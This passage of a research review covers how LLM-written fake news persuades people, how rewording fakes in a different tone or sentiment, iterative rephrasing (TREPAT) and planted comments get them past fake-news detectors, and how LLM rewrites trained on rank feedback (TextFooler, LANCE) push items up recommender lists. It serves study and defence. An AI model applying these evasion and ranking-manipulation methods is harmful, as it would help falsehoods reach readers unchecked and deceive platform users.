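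The falsehoods aren't necessarily what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from comparing all the experiments, where the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. People seem to respond to the amount of apparent evidence, which a persuader with a weak case can maintain by inventing claims.

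A news article with 25 claims might do less well than a conversation with 25, if only because readers could give up halfway through.

### Easy reading and repetition

People tend to judge information to be truer when it is easy to take in, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. In experiments, they rate a statement as slightly more likely to be true when it is printed clearly than when it is hard to read. They also rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones. This is called the illusory truth effect, and the usual explanation is that statements are easier to read the second time. The effect can occur even when a statement contradicts something the reader knows.

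LLM text might seem true because it reads smoothly. *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* examined true and false news in Portuguese and found the text of three LLMs more formal and coherent than human writing. It suggested that this could make fake news written by LLMs more credible.

LLM text is easier to read than human text by some measures and harder by others. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) found human text more complex than that of six LLMs. On a scale that rises with the share of uncommon words, human text averaged 8.5, while several models scored 1.0 or less. Scores that low are implausible for adult prose, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. In *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026), LLM imitations of Barack Obama used more predictable words than the originals but scored harder to read on an index based on long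 words and sentences.

The South African study by Schlippe and colleagues counts against the idea that text is simply more believable when it is easier to read. GPT-4o's fakes were slightly harder to read than the true articles (31.4 versus 33.7 on a scale where 100 is very easy), yet readers found the fakes slightly more credible. With ten articles of each kind, the study can't rule out a modest effect of readability. Smooth writing may also work mainly by not arousing suspicion, in which case it would add little once an article is as readable as ordinary news.

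Repetition may matter more, because one person with an LLM can publish the same claim in hundreds of articles that don't look like copies. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an early experiment in which GPT-2 produced credible-sounding articles from a single sentence of a *New York Times* story. When Hu and colleagues had newer LLMs write versions of existing news, most versions described the same event in different words. If the illusory truth effect carries over to such versions, readers could come to believe a claim because they keep seeing it, without noticing that every version has the same origin.

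Huang and colleagues put the average cost of writing an article at 1.45 US cents, and of checking it with an AI agent at about 17.9 cents. At those prices, $100 pays for roughly 6,900 fakes, and checking them all would cost about $1,230. Checking cost about 4 to 169 times as much as writing, depending on the model that wrote the article. These ratios exaggerate the problem when the articles are variations on one story, since a single check of the Saturday claim would cover every version of the library report. They are more worrying when each article makes a different claim. In either case, repetition affects only people who see the articles.

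### Style, audience and emotion

A text can also seem more credible by following the conventions of a trusted kind of writing. Kanaan and colleagues varied the form of their stories while keeping the topic and event fixed. The LLM that screened them accepted 90% of those written as third-person reports, but only 45% of those that gave the reader instructions. Its decisions were at best a rough guide to human opinion, since people rated the texts it accepted 3.24 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average, and those it rejected 2.95.

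However, most false claims in circulation don't look like official news. Kanaan and colleagues also went through more than 9,000 claims that fact-checkers had examined in 2023 and 2024. Between 12% and 15% were claims that a picture or video showed some event, while about 0.5% or less were claims that an official body had announced something. We may therefore learn little from experiments with polished announcements about the misinformation people usually encounter. Alternatively, fake announcements may look so genuine that fact-checkers rarely pick them out.

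In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3 adjusted its style to the format and wrote news that was less emotional than its posts. But even the posts contained about 90% fewer informal expressions than the human originals. Current models can imitate casual writing far better when told to, as the fake reviews in the study by Meng and colleagues showed.

Tailoring false text to its readers has so far proved less dangerous than it sounds. Wei and colleagues survey work on adapting false stories to a reader's community, ideology or emotional state, and on translating them for new regions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, giving the models personal information about participants added only 0.43 points of persuasion on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. The models could already respond to what each participant wrote, so personal information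 may have had little to add. Choosing the right topic or town might matter more for an article, which can't respond to its reader.

The evidence on emotional framing is harder to interpret. GPT-3's posts about COVID-19 contained 64% more positive-emotion words and 30% more negative-emotion words than the human originals, but neither difference was statistically significant for its news. Part of the gap in the posts arises because some of the "human" texts dryly described a rumour, while GPT-3's versions presented it as true. One described a photo that people had shared hundreds of times with a claim that it showed two doctors who had died, and GPT-3 turned this into a message of mourning.

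Other studies disagree even on whether LLM text is more positive or more negative than human text. It was more positive in the Portuguese news and in the imitations of well-known authors, but the South African fakes were more negative than the true articles. The LLM judge used by Kanaan and colleagues rated strongly one-sided stories as slightly less credible than mildly slanted ones, but slightly more likely to spread. If human readers react the same way, emotion would do more to get a fake shared than to get it believed.

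Research on "emotional prompting" doesn't settle the matter, because the term covers two different things. Wei and colleagues use it to mean framing a message with feelings such as fear or anger. In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) instead varied the politeness of their requests to older OpenAI models. They measured how often the models complied, not how emotional or convincing the resulting posts were. In one setting, GPT-3.5 produced disinformation for 94% of polite requests and 28% of impolite ones, while GPT-4 nearly always complied.

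### What can give a fake away

The details that make a fake convincing also make it easier to disprove. One call to the library would disprove the Saturday claim, and a staff list would show that Helen Marsh doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues noticed that each model reused a small set of names for some of its invented experts, so the same expert may appear in unrelated stories. Vague claims are harder to check, but they lack the specific details that seem to persuade people.

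Uniform style is another weakness. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) analysed sentence structure with a detailed computer grammar of English. Human news was more varied than the news written by any of the LLMs, and human authors differed more from one another than from an LLM, which resembled an average author. An average style can help a single article pass as human, but it makes fifty articles from supposedly independent local papers look suspiciously alike, because rewording them doesn't give each one a different author's habits. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* found that statistical analysis of style can identify machine-written Japanese that human readers have trouble recognising.

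A convincing text may also fail to reach anyone, because a recommender that compares embeddings does not measure whether a story is believable. How well an article fits the topic can change its rank directly, but a plausible quote matters only if it moves the article's embedding towards what a user has read before. If the recommender uses only headlines, as many news systems do, nothing in the body of the library report, including the false sentence about Saturdays, will affect its rank.

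## How do rewritten fakes get past fake-news detectors?

An attacker can often fool a detector that reads only an article's text by rewriting the fake in a different tone while keeping the false claim. This has worked against detectors of many designs, but it can also make a fake easier to catch, because some detectors treat an LLM's wording as a sign of falsehood.

### Learning tone instead of truth

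Suppose a developer trains a detector on 50 fake articles, 45 of them sensational, and 50 real articles, 45 of them sober. The rule "sensational means fake" gets 90 of the 100 right, so the detector can reach 90% accuracy without learning anything about the articles' claims. It will then give any sensational article a 90% chance of being fake and any sober one a 10% chance.

A detector gives the invented claim about Ashcombe Library a fake-news score of 90% when it is worded as "Heartless council SLAMS library doors on Saturday families!", and a platform would block it. The score drops to 10% when the claim is reworded as "The library will also stop opening on Saturdays", and the platform lets it through.

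| Test articles | Fakes caught (of 50) | Real articles accepted (of 50) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 45 | 45 | 90% |
| All fakes sober | 0 | 45 | 45% |
| All fakes sober, all real news sensational | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An attacker can create the conditions in the second row but not those in the third, which would require rewriting everyone else's real news. Researchers often test the third row anyway because it shows most clearly what a detector has learned, so their headline figures are worst cases.

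Relying on clues like these is called shortcut learning. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured it on 16 datasets. They had a small LLM rewrite the articles so that one tone went with fakes during training and with real news during testing. Five trainable detectors averaged 77% to 80% accuracy on the original articles, but only 7% to 15% when formal and informal tone were swapped. When sentiment was the planted clue, a detector also got better at judging whether unrelated texts were positive or negative, though it hadn't been trained for that task.

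Detectors can also rely on shortcuts when no text has been rewritten. When Wan and colleagues re-sorted existing celebrity news so that the link between perplexity and truth differed between training and testing, one detector's accuracy fell from 79% to 26%. The same re-sorting made little difference on several other datasets.

Two LLMs that were prompted to detect fake news, with no training for the task, performed about as well under these attacks as before, and Wan and colleagues conclude that such detectors are robust. But the test was easy for these models. They couldn't learn the shortcut because they never saw the rigged training data, and their accuracy had little room to fall because it started at 54% and 59%.

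### A drier style, a neutral tone

LLMs did much worse in an older experiment. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The attacker only has to guess which style the detector associates with truth, and doesn't need access to the detector.

All 13 detectors tested got worse on all three datasets. Their F1 scores, which are high only if a detector both catches most fakes and rarely flags real news, fell by between about 3 and 38 points out of 100. The largest drop was for Llama 2, an LLM, which fell from 71 to 33. An LLM can learn to associate tabloid style with falsehood from its general training, without any labelled examples of fake news.

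The size of the drop depended as much on the dataset as on the detector. The score of RoBERTa, a language model that developers often turn into a classifier, fell by 3 points on celebrity gossip, 11 on political news and 30 on a collection of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The fakes in that last collection have especially distinctive styles, so a detector can learn more from style and loses more when rewriting changes it.

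Wu and colleagues responded with SheepDog, a detector that trains on three versions of each article: the original, a sober rewrite and a sensational one. Its training loss has three parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{label}} + \text{loss}_{\text{style}} + \text{loss}_{\text{reasons}}$$

The first part penalises wrong verdicts on the original. The second penalises differences between the verdict on the original and those on the rewrites, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. This distance is 1.76 if a detector gives one version a 90% chance of being fake and another 10%, but only 0.01 if it gives them 90% and 85%. The third part trains the detector to name faults in the fakes, such as a lack of credible sources.

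Under attack, SheepDog scored 81 on political news and 86 on the satire and propaganda, compared with 76 and 52 for RoBERTa. Nearly all of the gain came from training on rewrites, since without them SheepDog scored within a point of RoBERTa on all three datasets. But GPT-3.5 had produced both the training rewrites and the attacks, so these results show only that SheepDog resists rewrites like those it was trained on.

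Changing an article's sentiment is a less familiar kind of rewrite, but it caused detectors more trouble. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, had an LLM rewrite articles this way while keeping the facts. When they made fake political stories positive and real ones negative, the RoBERTa detector's score fell from 81 to 60 and SheepDog's from 90 to 78.

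Fakes rewritten in a neutral tone evaded detection most often, at least when the detector was a prompted LLM. Llama 3.1 had correctly flagged 267 fakes in the celebrity news. It classified 128 of them as real after a neutral rewrite, compared with 26 after a positive rewrite and 34 after a negative one. These counts are closer to what an attacker could achieve than the scores above, because they cover only fakes. But they make the detector look better than it was, because they leave out another 525 fakes that it had missed before any rewriting.

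Tahmasebi and colleagues propose a defence called AdSent, which uses an LLM to rewrite every article in a neutral tone, both during training and before classifying it. This limits how much sentiment can affect the result. AdSent scored 88 on neutral political news and 78 on neutral celebrity news. On the CNN and tabloid rewrites, it scored 84 to 88, compared with 80 to 82 for SheepDog. Some of this advantage may come from AdSent's underlying model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1, which is much larger than SheepDog's.

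Wan and colleagues tried the same idea with paraphrases and summaries as well as neutral rewrites. It helped a lot, but often not enough. Against ordinary LLM paraphrasing, the best version of the defence raised one detector's accuracy from 17% to 44%, and none of the five detectors got above 50%.

### Rephrasing until the verdict changes

The attacks described so far rewrite an article once, without testing the result against the detector. An attacker who can see the detector's response can keep trying new wordings until one gets through. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) limited this search to 50 attempts per text because they estimated that social media platforms allow between 10 and 100 posts a day.

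Their method, TREPAT, works as follows:

1. It splits the text into short fragments and has a small LLM rephrase each one.
2. It breaks each rephrasing into separate changes, such as "is resulting in" becoming "has caused".
3. It applies one change at a time and submits each new version to the detector.
4. It keeps the five versions that have most weakened the original verdict, adds further changes to those, and stops when the verdict flips.

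A simpler version skips the second step and uses whole rephrasings. The table shows the share of texts for which each method flipped the verdict of a detector built on BERT, an older language model. It includes BERT-ATTACK, which swaps single words, for comparison.

| What the detector judged | Average words | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT | Whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, for propaganda | 24 | 35% | 39% | 56% |
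| Claims with evidence, for truth | 41 | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Twitter threads, for rumours | 320 | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| News articles, for extreme partisanship | 709 | 0% | 19% | 30% |

Long texts are harder to attack when the number of attempts is limited. BERT-ATTACK starts by testing how much each word affects the detector's output, and on a news article it runs out of attempts before it changes anything. An LLM can propose many useful changes without querying the detector, so it still succeeds on some articles. Detectors built on newer and larger models were not consistently harder to fool.

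These rates count any changed verdict, including a credible text that the detector now rejects, and an article can be extremely partisan without being false, so the rates don't translate directly into fakes published. TREPAT also needs the detector's numerical score after every attempt, whereas a user of a real platform typically learns only whether a post was accepted or removed. Przybyła and colleagues kept this requirement partly to stop attackers from using their tool as it stands.

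Informal rewrites were the best at getting the sentences, claims and news articles past detectors, while formal rewrites worked best for the Twitter threads, so a sober tone is not always the best way to make a fake pass as true. In each case, the most effective style was the one furthest from the original. A detector may fail simply because the text no longer resembles its training data, whether the rewrite made it more formal or less.

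### Comments that change the verdict

Some detectors also use the comments under an article, since readers often point out falsehoods there. An attacker can influence these detectors by posting comments, without editing the article. *MALCOM* (2020) introduced this attack, using a program that generated relevant comments to mislead a detector. In one example, the comments made a detector label a real story as fake, so an attacker can also use the method against other people's articles.

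Ahmed and Spezzano (2026), in *A New Attack Surface*, used an LLM to try to fool detectors by adding comments to an article. They first used SHAP, which estimates how much each word pushed a detector towards "real" or "fake". The LLM then wrote comments containing the influential words. They tested the attack on three detectors, including RoBERTa and dEFEND, which was designed to read comments. The attack succeeded more often than earlier comment attacks, including *MALCOM*, and its comments were still natural and relevant.

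To estimate how much each word influences the detector, an attacker needs many scores from it, or from a stand-in that behaves like it, so an ordinary commenter couldn't easily copy this first step. Posting the comment is easy, and the attacker may not have to write it. Wei and colleagues describe attacks that reuse genuine comments chosen because they mislead the detector. A platform can block all of these attacks by showing its detector only the article, but then the detector can't use honest comments that point out a fake.

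### When a rewrite makes a fake more suspicious

Detectors can be better at catching fake news written by an LLM than fake news written by humans, which is close to the opposite of what the evidence above suggests. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten detectors on real news by humans, fake news by humans and fake news by ChatGPT. On celebrity news, the detectors caught at least 98% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human ones.

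The detectors were picking out machine-written text rather than ChatGPT's lies, because every machine-written article in their training data was fake. When Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase true celebrity news, the detectors accepted only 24% to 58% of it as real. One version of RoBERTa accepted 24% of the paraphrases, compared with 81% of true articles by humans. Adding true paraphrased articles to the training data meant that machine authorship was no longer a sure sign of a fake, and the same version then accepted 91% of the paraphrases. It also caught 84% of the human-written fakes, up from 78%.

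A follow-up, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, showed that the bias can run either way. They varied who had written the real and the fake articles in RoBERTa's training set, then measured how many machine-written fakes it caught:

| Real news in training | Fake news in training | Machine-written fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| All by machine | All by humans | 4% |
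| Half by machine | All by humans | 20% |
| All by machine | One third by machine | 98% |
| All by humans | One third by machine | About 99% |

In the first row, machine wording was a perfect clue that an article was real, so nearly every machine-written fake got past the detector. It was an equally reliable clue that an article was fake in the last row.

This explains why rewriting can make a fake either harder or easier to detect. An LLM's rewrite usually changes the tone and leaves traces of machine wording, and a detector may respond to both. In the toy detector, a sober tone contributes −2.2 to the score, which gives the article a 10% chance of being fake. Suppose the detector has also learned to add 3 for machine wording. A sober machine rewrite then scores 0.8, or a 69% chance, and the platform blocks it. If newsrooms start using LLMs and the developer retrains the detector on their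 articles, the 3 may fall to 0, and the same rewrite gets 10% again.

SheepDog's results show how hard it is to predict which effect will be stronger. On the neutral version of Tahmasebi and colleagues' celebrity news, in which an LLM had rewritten every article, SheepDog caught 96% of the fakes but accepted only 7% of the real articles. A neutral rewrite would not have helped an attacker there, but a platform couldn't use a detector that rejects 93% of real news. The reason for this result is unclear, because SheepDog had trained on machine rewrites of both real and fake articles. It may have learned to ignore GPT-3.5's style but not another model's.

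False alarms may be the bigger problem for a platform. More and more honest writers use LLMs to edit or translate their work, and a detector trained on the wrong mix of human-written and machine-written articles will flag that work as fake. Su, Cardie and Nakov got the most balanced results by training only on human-written real and fake news. On an unfamiliar subject, however, performance dropped less when the training data also included machine-written real and fake news. Even with these added, the share of real human-written articles that a RoBERTa detector trained on celebrity news accepted as real fell by 44 percentage points when it was tested on political news.

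### Is it still the same falsehood?

An attack on a fake-news detector succeeds only if the text that gets through is still false. Swapping words can easily break this condition. In one case, BERT-ATTACK fooled a detector by replacing the newspaper name *Guardian* with "forward", which made the sentence ungrammatical and removed a key piece of information.

LLMs rarely make such crude errors, but they tend to soften claims. Wu and colleagues used a gossip story that said photos showed a president's daughter smoking marijuana. In GPT-3.5's sober version, the photos "allegedly" showed her doing so. Readers may take away the same thing from both versions, but the second asserts less, so a detector that flags only the first may be responding to a real difference in what they claim.

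There is only limited evidence that the rewrites keep the original facts. Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 itself to compare the central claims of original articles with those of their sober rewrites, and by this measure 86% to 89% carried over. They checked the kind of rewrites they used for training, but not the CNN-style attacks. In the sentiment study, an expert compared 30 articles with their rewrites. All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts, but only seven of the ten negative ones did, mostly because the LLM had altered quotes. With only ten neutral rewrites in the sample, their true failure rate could still be as high as about one in four.

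Przybyła and colleagues had two linguists compare TREPAT's texts with those of rival attacks. When the linguists had a preference, they chose TREPAT's text as better at keeping the meaning in 64% to 75% of cases. Even so, both texts in a pair could have lost the original claim. The high success of whole rephrasings on propaganda sentences in the table above deserves particular caution, because their similarity to the original was only 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for TREPAT's smaller changes.

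The best evidence comes from Wan and colleagues. Their three expert annotators found that about 91% of rewrites were still as true or as false as the original. The other 9% or so can make an attack look much more successful than it was. Suppose an attacker rewrites 100 fakes that a detector had caught, and 30 of them now pass, but 9 of the 100 have lost their false claim. If all 9 are among the 30 that passed, only 21 attacks succeeded. This could well happen, since removing the false claim is one way to make an article look true. To know the real success rate, researchers would have to check the rewrites that passed, rather than a sample of all rewrites.

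### Training against an attacker who adapts

SheepDog and AdSent are built to handle rewrites that their designers anticipated, but a determined attacker will look for others. In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024), an LLM turned real news into fakes and repeatedly revised them using a detector's written explanations of what had given them away. The detector was GPT-4o with access to related news articles. The revisions lowered its ROC-AUC by 17.5 points. ROC-AUC is the percent chance that a detector rates a random real article as more likely to be real than a random fake, so guessing scores 50.

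RADAR, the system by Ma and colleagues whose fakes imitate the style of similar real articles, uses this kind of contest as a training method. In each of five rounds, a generator writes 500 fakes, and a small detector trains on them and 500 real articles. The detector also retrieves three related passages from a collection of about 811,000 news articles to compare with the story. After each round, the generator receives a list of the words that most influenced the detector, reasons its fakes failed, and suggestions for improving them, and then tries again.

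RADAR's detectors scored 74 to 76 on the fakes from Chen and colleagues. Detectors trained on the same number of fakes from a generator that never adapted scored 64 to 71. RADAR's detectors relied heavily on retrieval and scored only 60 to 68 without it.

Ma and colleagues tested RADAR's detectors on fakes written by GPT-5.3 Instant, which was not used in training and is much stronger than the small generators in the contest. The detectors scored about 69 or 70, 3 to 5 points better than the best alternative training method. So most of the advantage from adaptive training carried over, but the detectors still rated a fake as more credible than a real article about three times in ten, which is too often for a platform to block articles automatically.

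Retrieval helps only when someone has already covered the story. It made no difference when the retrieved passages shared little wording with the article, while closer matches added 9 to 11 points. A false report about Saturday hours at one town's library would probably lack close matches, as would an early report of a genuine event.

RADAR may also rely on a shortcut, treating machine wording as a sign that an article is fake. Its training pairs real articles from news outlets with fakes from an LLM, the same mixture that led the detectors of Su and colleagues to do this. The tests didn't include true articles rewritten by an LLM, so a high score can't rule out the shortcut. No one checked the fakes by hand either, and some may not be false. For example, one fake attributed an explosion to a gas line, which could have turned out to be the real cause.

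## How can a seller or publisher raise an item's rank by rewriting its text?

An attacker who can test wordings on a recommender, or train an LLM on the results of such tests, can raise an item's average rank by editing only its text. Asking an LLM to make the text more appealing raises the rank much less, and sometimes lowers it. But these findings come from experiments with small recommenders and old data, and most of the promoted items stayed far from the top of the list.

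### The attacker's objective

The attacker starts with a text t and looks for a rewrite t′ that achieves

$$\min_{t'} \; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \text{rank}(t', u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(t, t') \ge \tau$$

where U is the set of users, rank(t′, u) is the item's position in user u's list (1 is the top), S measures how similar the two texts are in meaning, and τ is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept.

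Average rank and exposure don't always improve together. Suppose a publisher rewrites two articles, and one rises from 90th place to 40th while the other falls from 10,000th to 11,000th. Their average rank gets worse by 475 places. But if users see only the first 50 articles, the publisher has gained a visible article, and the one that fell was already out of view.

### Swapping words until exposure rises

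In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked RecFormer, a recommender that represents each product by its words and each user by the products they have bought. They used Amazon data on sports goods, beauty products and toys, and changed only the titles of a randomly chosen tenth of the products.

The two main approaches were asking ChatGPT for more attractive titles and using TextFooler, an older program. TextFooler finds the most influential words in a text and replaces them with near-synonyms, checking the recommender's response after each change. The table shows the average share of users who had a target product in their top 50 recommendations.

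| Products | Original title | ChatGPT's title | TextFooler's title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.28% | 0.29% (up 3.9%) | 1.55% (up 448%) |
| Beauty | 0.46% | 0.58% (up 27.2%) | 2.84% (up 520%) |
| Toys | 0.44% | 0.55% (up 24.7%) | 2.23% (up 409%) |

TextFooler's titles had an exposure of 2.84%, about seven times the average. Each user's recommendations have only 50 places and there were 12,101 beauty products, so the average product reaches about 0.41% of users.

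ChatGPT's titles were more fluent, with lower perplexity than the originals in all three categories. TextFooler's titles had about the same perplexity as the originals for sports goods and toys, but higher perplexity for beauty products (961 against 612). ChatGPT also kept slightly more of the meaning, with an average similarity to the original of about 0.80 (1 is identical), compared with 0.76 for TextFooler.

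The successful changes had little to do with making items more appealing. A toy from the "Little People" range was in the top 50 for 1.1% of users. That figure rose to 7.0% when TextFooler changed "People" to "Inhabitants", and also when another program misspelled the word as "ePople". The misspelling would not make the title more attractive to shoppers, but it changed the numbers that RecFormer computed from the title. Adding stock words of praise lowered exposure by about 15% for sports goods and beauty products and made no difference for toys.

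TextFooler needed an average of 84 to 104 tests per title, and each test measured the item's exposure across a random tenth of all users. For one beauty product, that means checking roughly 230,000 recommendation lists. An ordinary seller can't do this, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly querying a large live system would be hard.

These figures are for a version of RecFormer with no extra training on these products. After such training, TextFooler still roughly quadrupled exposure, but ChatGPT's titles now lowered it by 18% for beauty products and 9% for toys, and barely changed it for sports goods.

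Popular products gained more from the attack than unpopular ones, whose sellers would need it most. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* reports a harder test, on the five least popular items in each of three catalogues. Four programs like TextFooler changed the items' titles, but the rate at which these items appeared in users' top 50 never rose above 0.13%. The paper's own attack is stronger, but it also uses fake accounts.

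### Training a model on rank and readability

TextFooler has to start again with every title. In *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024) instead trained a language model to write product descriptions that rank well. They first trained it on the shop's existing descriptions, so that it learned how such texts usually read. Then they trained it on two goals at once:

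$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_{u,i} \max\left(s_u^{\max} - s_{u,i} + m,\; 0\right)$$

The first part is the usual loss for predicting the next word, which keeps the text readable. In the second part, s_{u,i} is the recommender's score for target item i and user u, and s^max is the highest score any item gets for that user. The margin m is set to 0.01, and λ sets how much rank counts relative to readability.

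In the toy recommender from the first section, article C scored 0.30 and the leader, article A, scored 0.74. C's contribution to the second part is 0.74 − 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.45. A rewrite that raises C's score to 0.60 reduces this to 0.15. At a score of 0.75 it reaches zero, and only readability then matters for this user. Without the cut-off at zero, training might keep raising the score of an item already at the top, at the expense of the text.

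To train this way, the attacker has to know how small changes in a text affect the recommender's scores, which normally requires access to its internals. An attacker without that access can instead train a second model to reproduce the scores and use it in place of the recommender.

Oh and colleagues tested four recommenders on Amazon books and also tested one of them, HybridMF, on electronics and films. On books, HybridMF ranked the original descriptions 542nd on average. The trained model's rewrites averaged 366th with access to HybridMF's internals and 385th with a stand-in for HybridMF. Rewrites by GPT-4, which had no feedback, averaged 580th, worse than the originals.

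GPT-4 improved the average rank in the other five tests, by less than one place in one of them and by 111 places in electronics, so rewriting without feedback can work. But the trained model, which is far smaller at 350 million parameters, did better than GPT-4 in all six tests, even when it had only a stand-in to learn from.

These ranks probably don't cover the whole catalogue. Books picked at random from 10,000 should average about 5,000th place, so a starting rank of about 550 suggests that the targets were ranked within a sample of roughly 1,100. FDSA, the recommender hardest to influence, depends more on an item's identity than on its text. Its average rank for the targets improved only from 550 to 515.

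The evidence on readability is limited. Five people each looked at 20 sets of three descriptions and picked the most realistic one in each set. They chose the trained model's text 32 times and GPT-2's text 9 times, though GPT-2 was a weak comparison even then. If they always made a choice, they picked the original the other 59 times. The training loss does not reward accuracy, and some rewrites contained invented details. The paper argues that this matters little to an attacker who only wants a higher rank.

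An attacker can also give a larger LLM some of the small model's rewrites as examples to imitate. With Llama 2, this improved the average rank from 552 to 433 on one book recommender, but only from 542 to 536 on HybridMF. In one case, Llama 2 turned a book's author into its main character.

### LANCE: learning from rewrites that worked

News is harder to attack item by item, because articles go stale so quickly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LANCE*, therefore trained a model on older articles and used it to rewrite new ones. LANCE works in five steps:

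1. GPT-4o rewrites 3,000 older articles from the Microsoft News dataset in 14 ways each, using five writing styles, three sentiments and six author personas. That makes about 42,000 rewrites.
2. The attacker runs the rewrites through the recommender and records their ranks.
3. A filter keeps a rewrite as a success if the original was outside the top 50 and the rewrite is inside it. Rewrites that fail to improve the rank become examples of failure.
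4. A smaller LLM, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trains on pairs of successful and failed rewrites of the same article.
5. The trained model rewrites 300 newer articles without testing them on the recommender.

The filter counts a rise from 60th to 30th place but not one from 90th to 60th, because users rarely look far down the list.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training LLMs towards answers that people prefer. Here the recommender's ranking takes the place of human preference. For an article t with a successful rewrite s⁺ and a failed one s⁻, the loss is

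$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(s^+ \mid t)}{p_0(s^+ \mid t)} - \beta \log \frac{p(s^- \mid t)}{p_0(s^- \mid t)}\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to a rewrite, p₀ is the probability that the same model gave it before training, and σ is the conversion 1/(1 + e^(−x)) that detectors use to turn a score into a probability. The constant β was 0.1.

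Before training, both fractions equal 1, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the successful rewrite ten times as likely as before and the failed one a tenth as likely, the difference in the brackets becomes 0.46, σ rises to 0.61, and the loss falls to 0.49. Comparing with p₀ makes the model learn what separates the two rewrites, rather than just which one it was already more likely to write. The training needs only the ranks of the rewrites, so the attacker doesn't need access to the recommender's internals.

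Zhao and colleagues attacked three academic recommenders: NAML, which uses headlines, abstracts and categories; NRMS, which uses only headlines; and LSTUR, which uses headlines and topics. The table gives the average rank of the 300 target articles, where a lower number is better. "Joint training" is Oh and colleagues' method, adapted to news.

| Recommender | Original | GPT-4o, no feedback | Joint training | LANCE | Places gained by LANCE |
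|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 21,001 | 22,193 | 20,604 | 18,125 | 2,876 |
| NRMS | 20,970 | 22,901 | 21,182 | 18,677 | 2,293 |
| LSTUR | 20,811 | 22,241 | 21,013 | 19,375 | 1,436 |

The last column is the original rank minus LANCE's rank. (The paper gives an improvement of 2,479 places for NAML, but that is the gap between LANCE and joint training. Its figures for NRMS and LSTUR do compare LANCE with the original.)

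GPT-4o's rewrites made the average rank worse on all three recommenders, and showing it popular articles from the same category didn't fix this. The rewrites were still fluent, with a perplexity of 124 on the texts that NAML uses, compared with 144 for the originals. Llama 3.1's rewrites had a perplexity of 75 before LANCE's training and 80 after it. An attacker can easily get fluent text from any recent LLM, but information about what the recommender ranks highly is harder to get.

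LANCE nearly tripled the target articles' exposure on NAML, from 0.29 to 0.79. The paper defines exposure as a proportion of users, but these figures are about 50 times the share of top-50 places that the targets filled, so they are almost certainly the average number of target articles in a user's top 50. Since there were 300 targets, the average target appeared in the top 50 of about 0.10% of users before the rewriting and still only 0.26%, or about one user in 380, after it.

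GPT-4o's rewrites also raised exposure on NAML, from 0.29 to 0.43, even though they made the average rank worse. As with the publisher's two articles above, a few rewrites probably rose high enough to be seen while many others fell.

### Does feedback get an article to the top?

Newer LLMs without feedback may be better at raising an item's rank than GPT-4o was. *PACT* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attacks on the same three types of recommender with Google's Gemma 4 models, changing only headlines. It gave the same rewriting instruction to a large Gemma 4 model and a much smaller one given LANCE's training, so comparing the two is a good test of what feedback adds.

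Feedback raised items' ranks more than a larger model did. In the paper's average ranks, the large model without feedback gained 196 places on NRMS but lost 98 on NAML and 384 on LSTUR. The smaller model with LANCE's feedback training gained 2,275 places on NRMS, 1,444 on NAML and 959 on LSTUR. Joint training also raised ranks on all three this time, by 672 to 1,789 places.

The top of the list looks different. Here is the average number of target articles in a user's top 50 in the same experiment:

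| Recommender | Large model, no feedback | Smaller model, LANCE training |
|---|---|---|
| NAML | 0.124 | 0.134 |
| NRMS | 0.395 | 0.315 |
| LSTUR | 0.202 | 0.150 |

On two of the three recommenders, the rewrites made without feedback reached the top 50 more often, despite their worse average rank. These figures compare the two attacks only with each other, so either may have raised or lowered exposure relative to the original headlines. Still, they conflict with the earlier results, in which LANCE beat GPT-4o on both measures. The evidence that feedback improves average rank is strong, but there is weaker evidence that it moves more items into the positions readers see.

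The average gain is also modest relative to the size of the list. Chen and colleagues ranked 42,416 articles, and the ranks in the original LANCE experiment suggest a list of about the same length. On NAML, LANCE moved the average target from the middle of such a list to about 43% of the way down, which still leaves it below about 18,000 other articles, too far down for readers to reach by scrolling.

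A real news site may rank only a few hundred fresh articles for each user, so the same relative gain could matter more there. In a list of 100, an article would rise from about 50th place to 43rd, or from 12th to 5th if articles near the top gained as much. Nobody has shown that the gains carry over to such short lists.

### Tone, slant and traces

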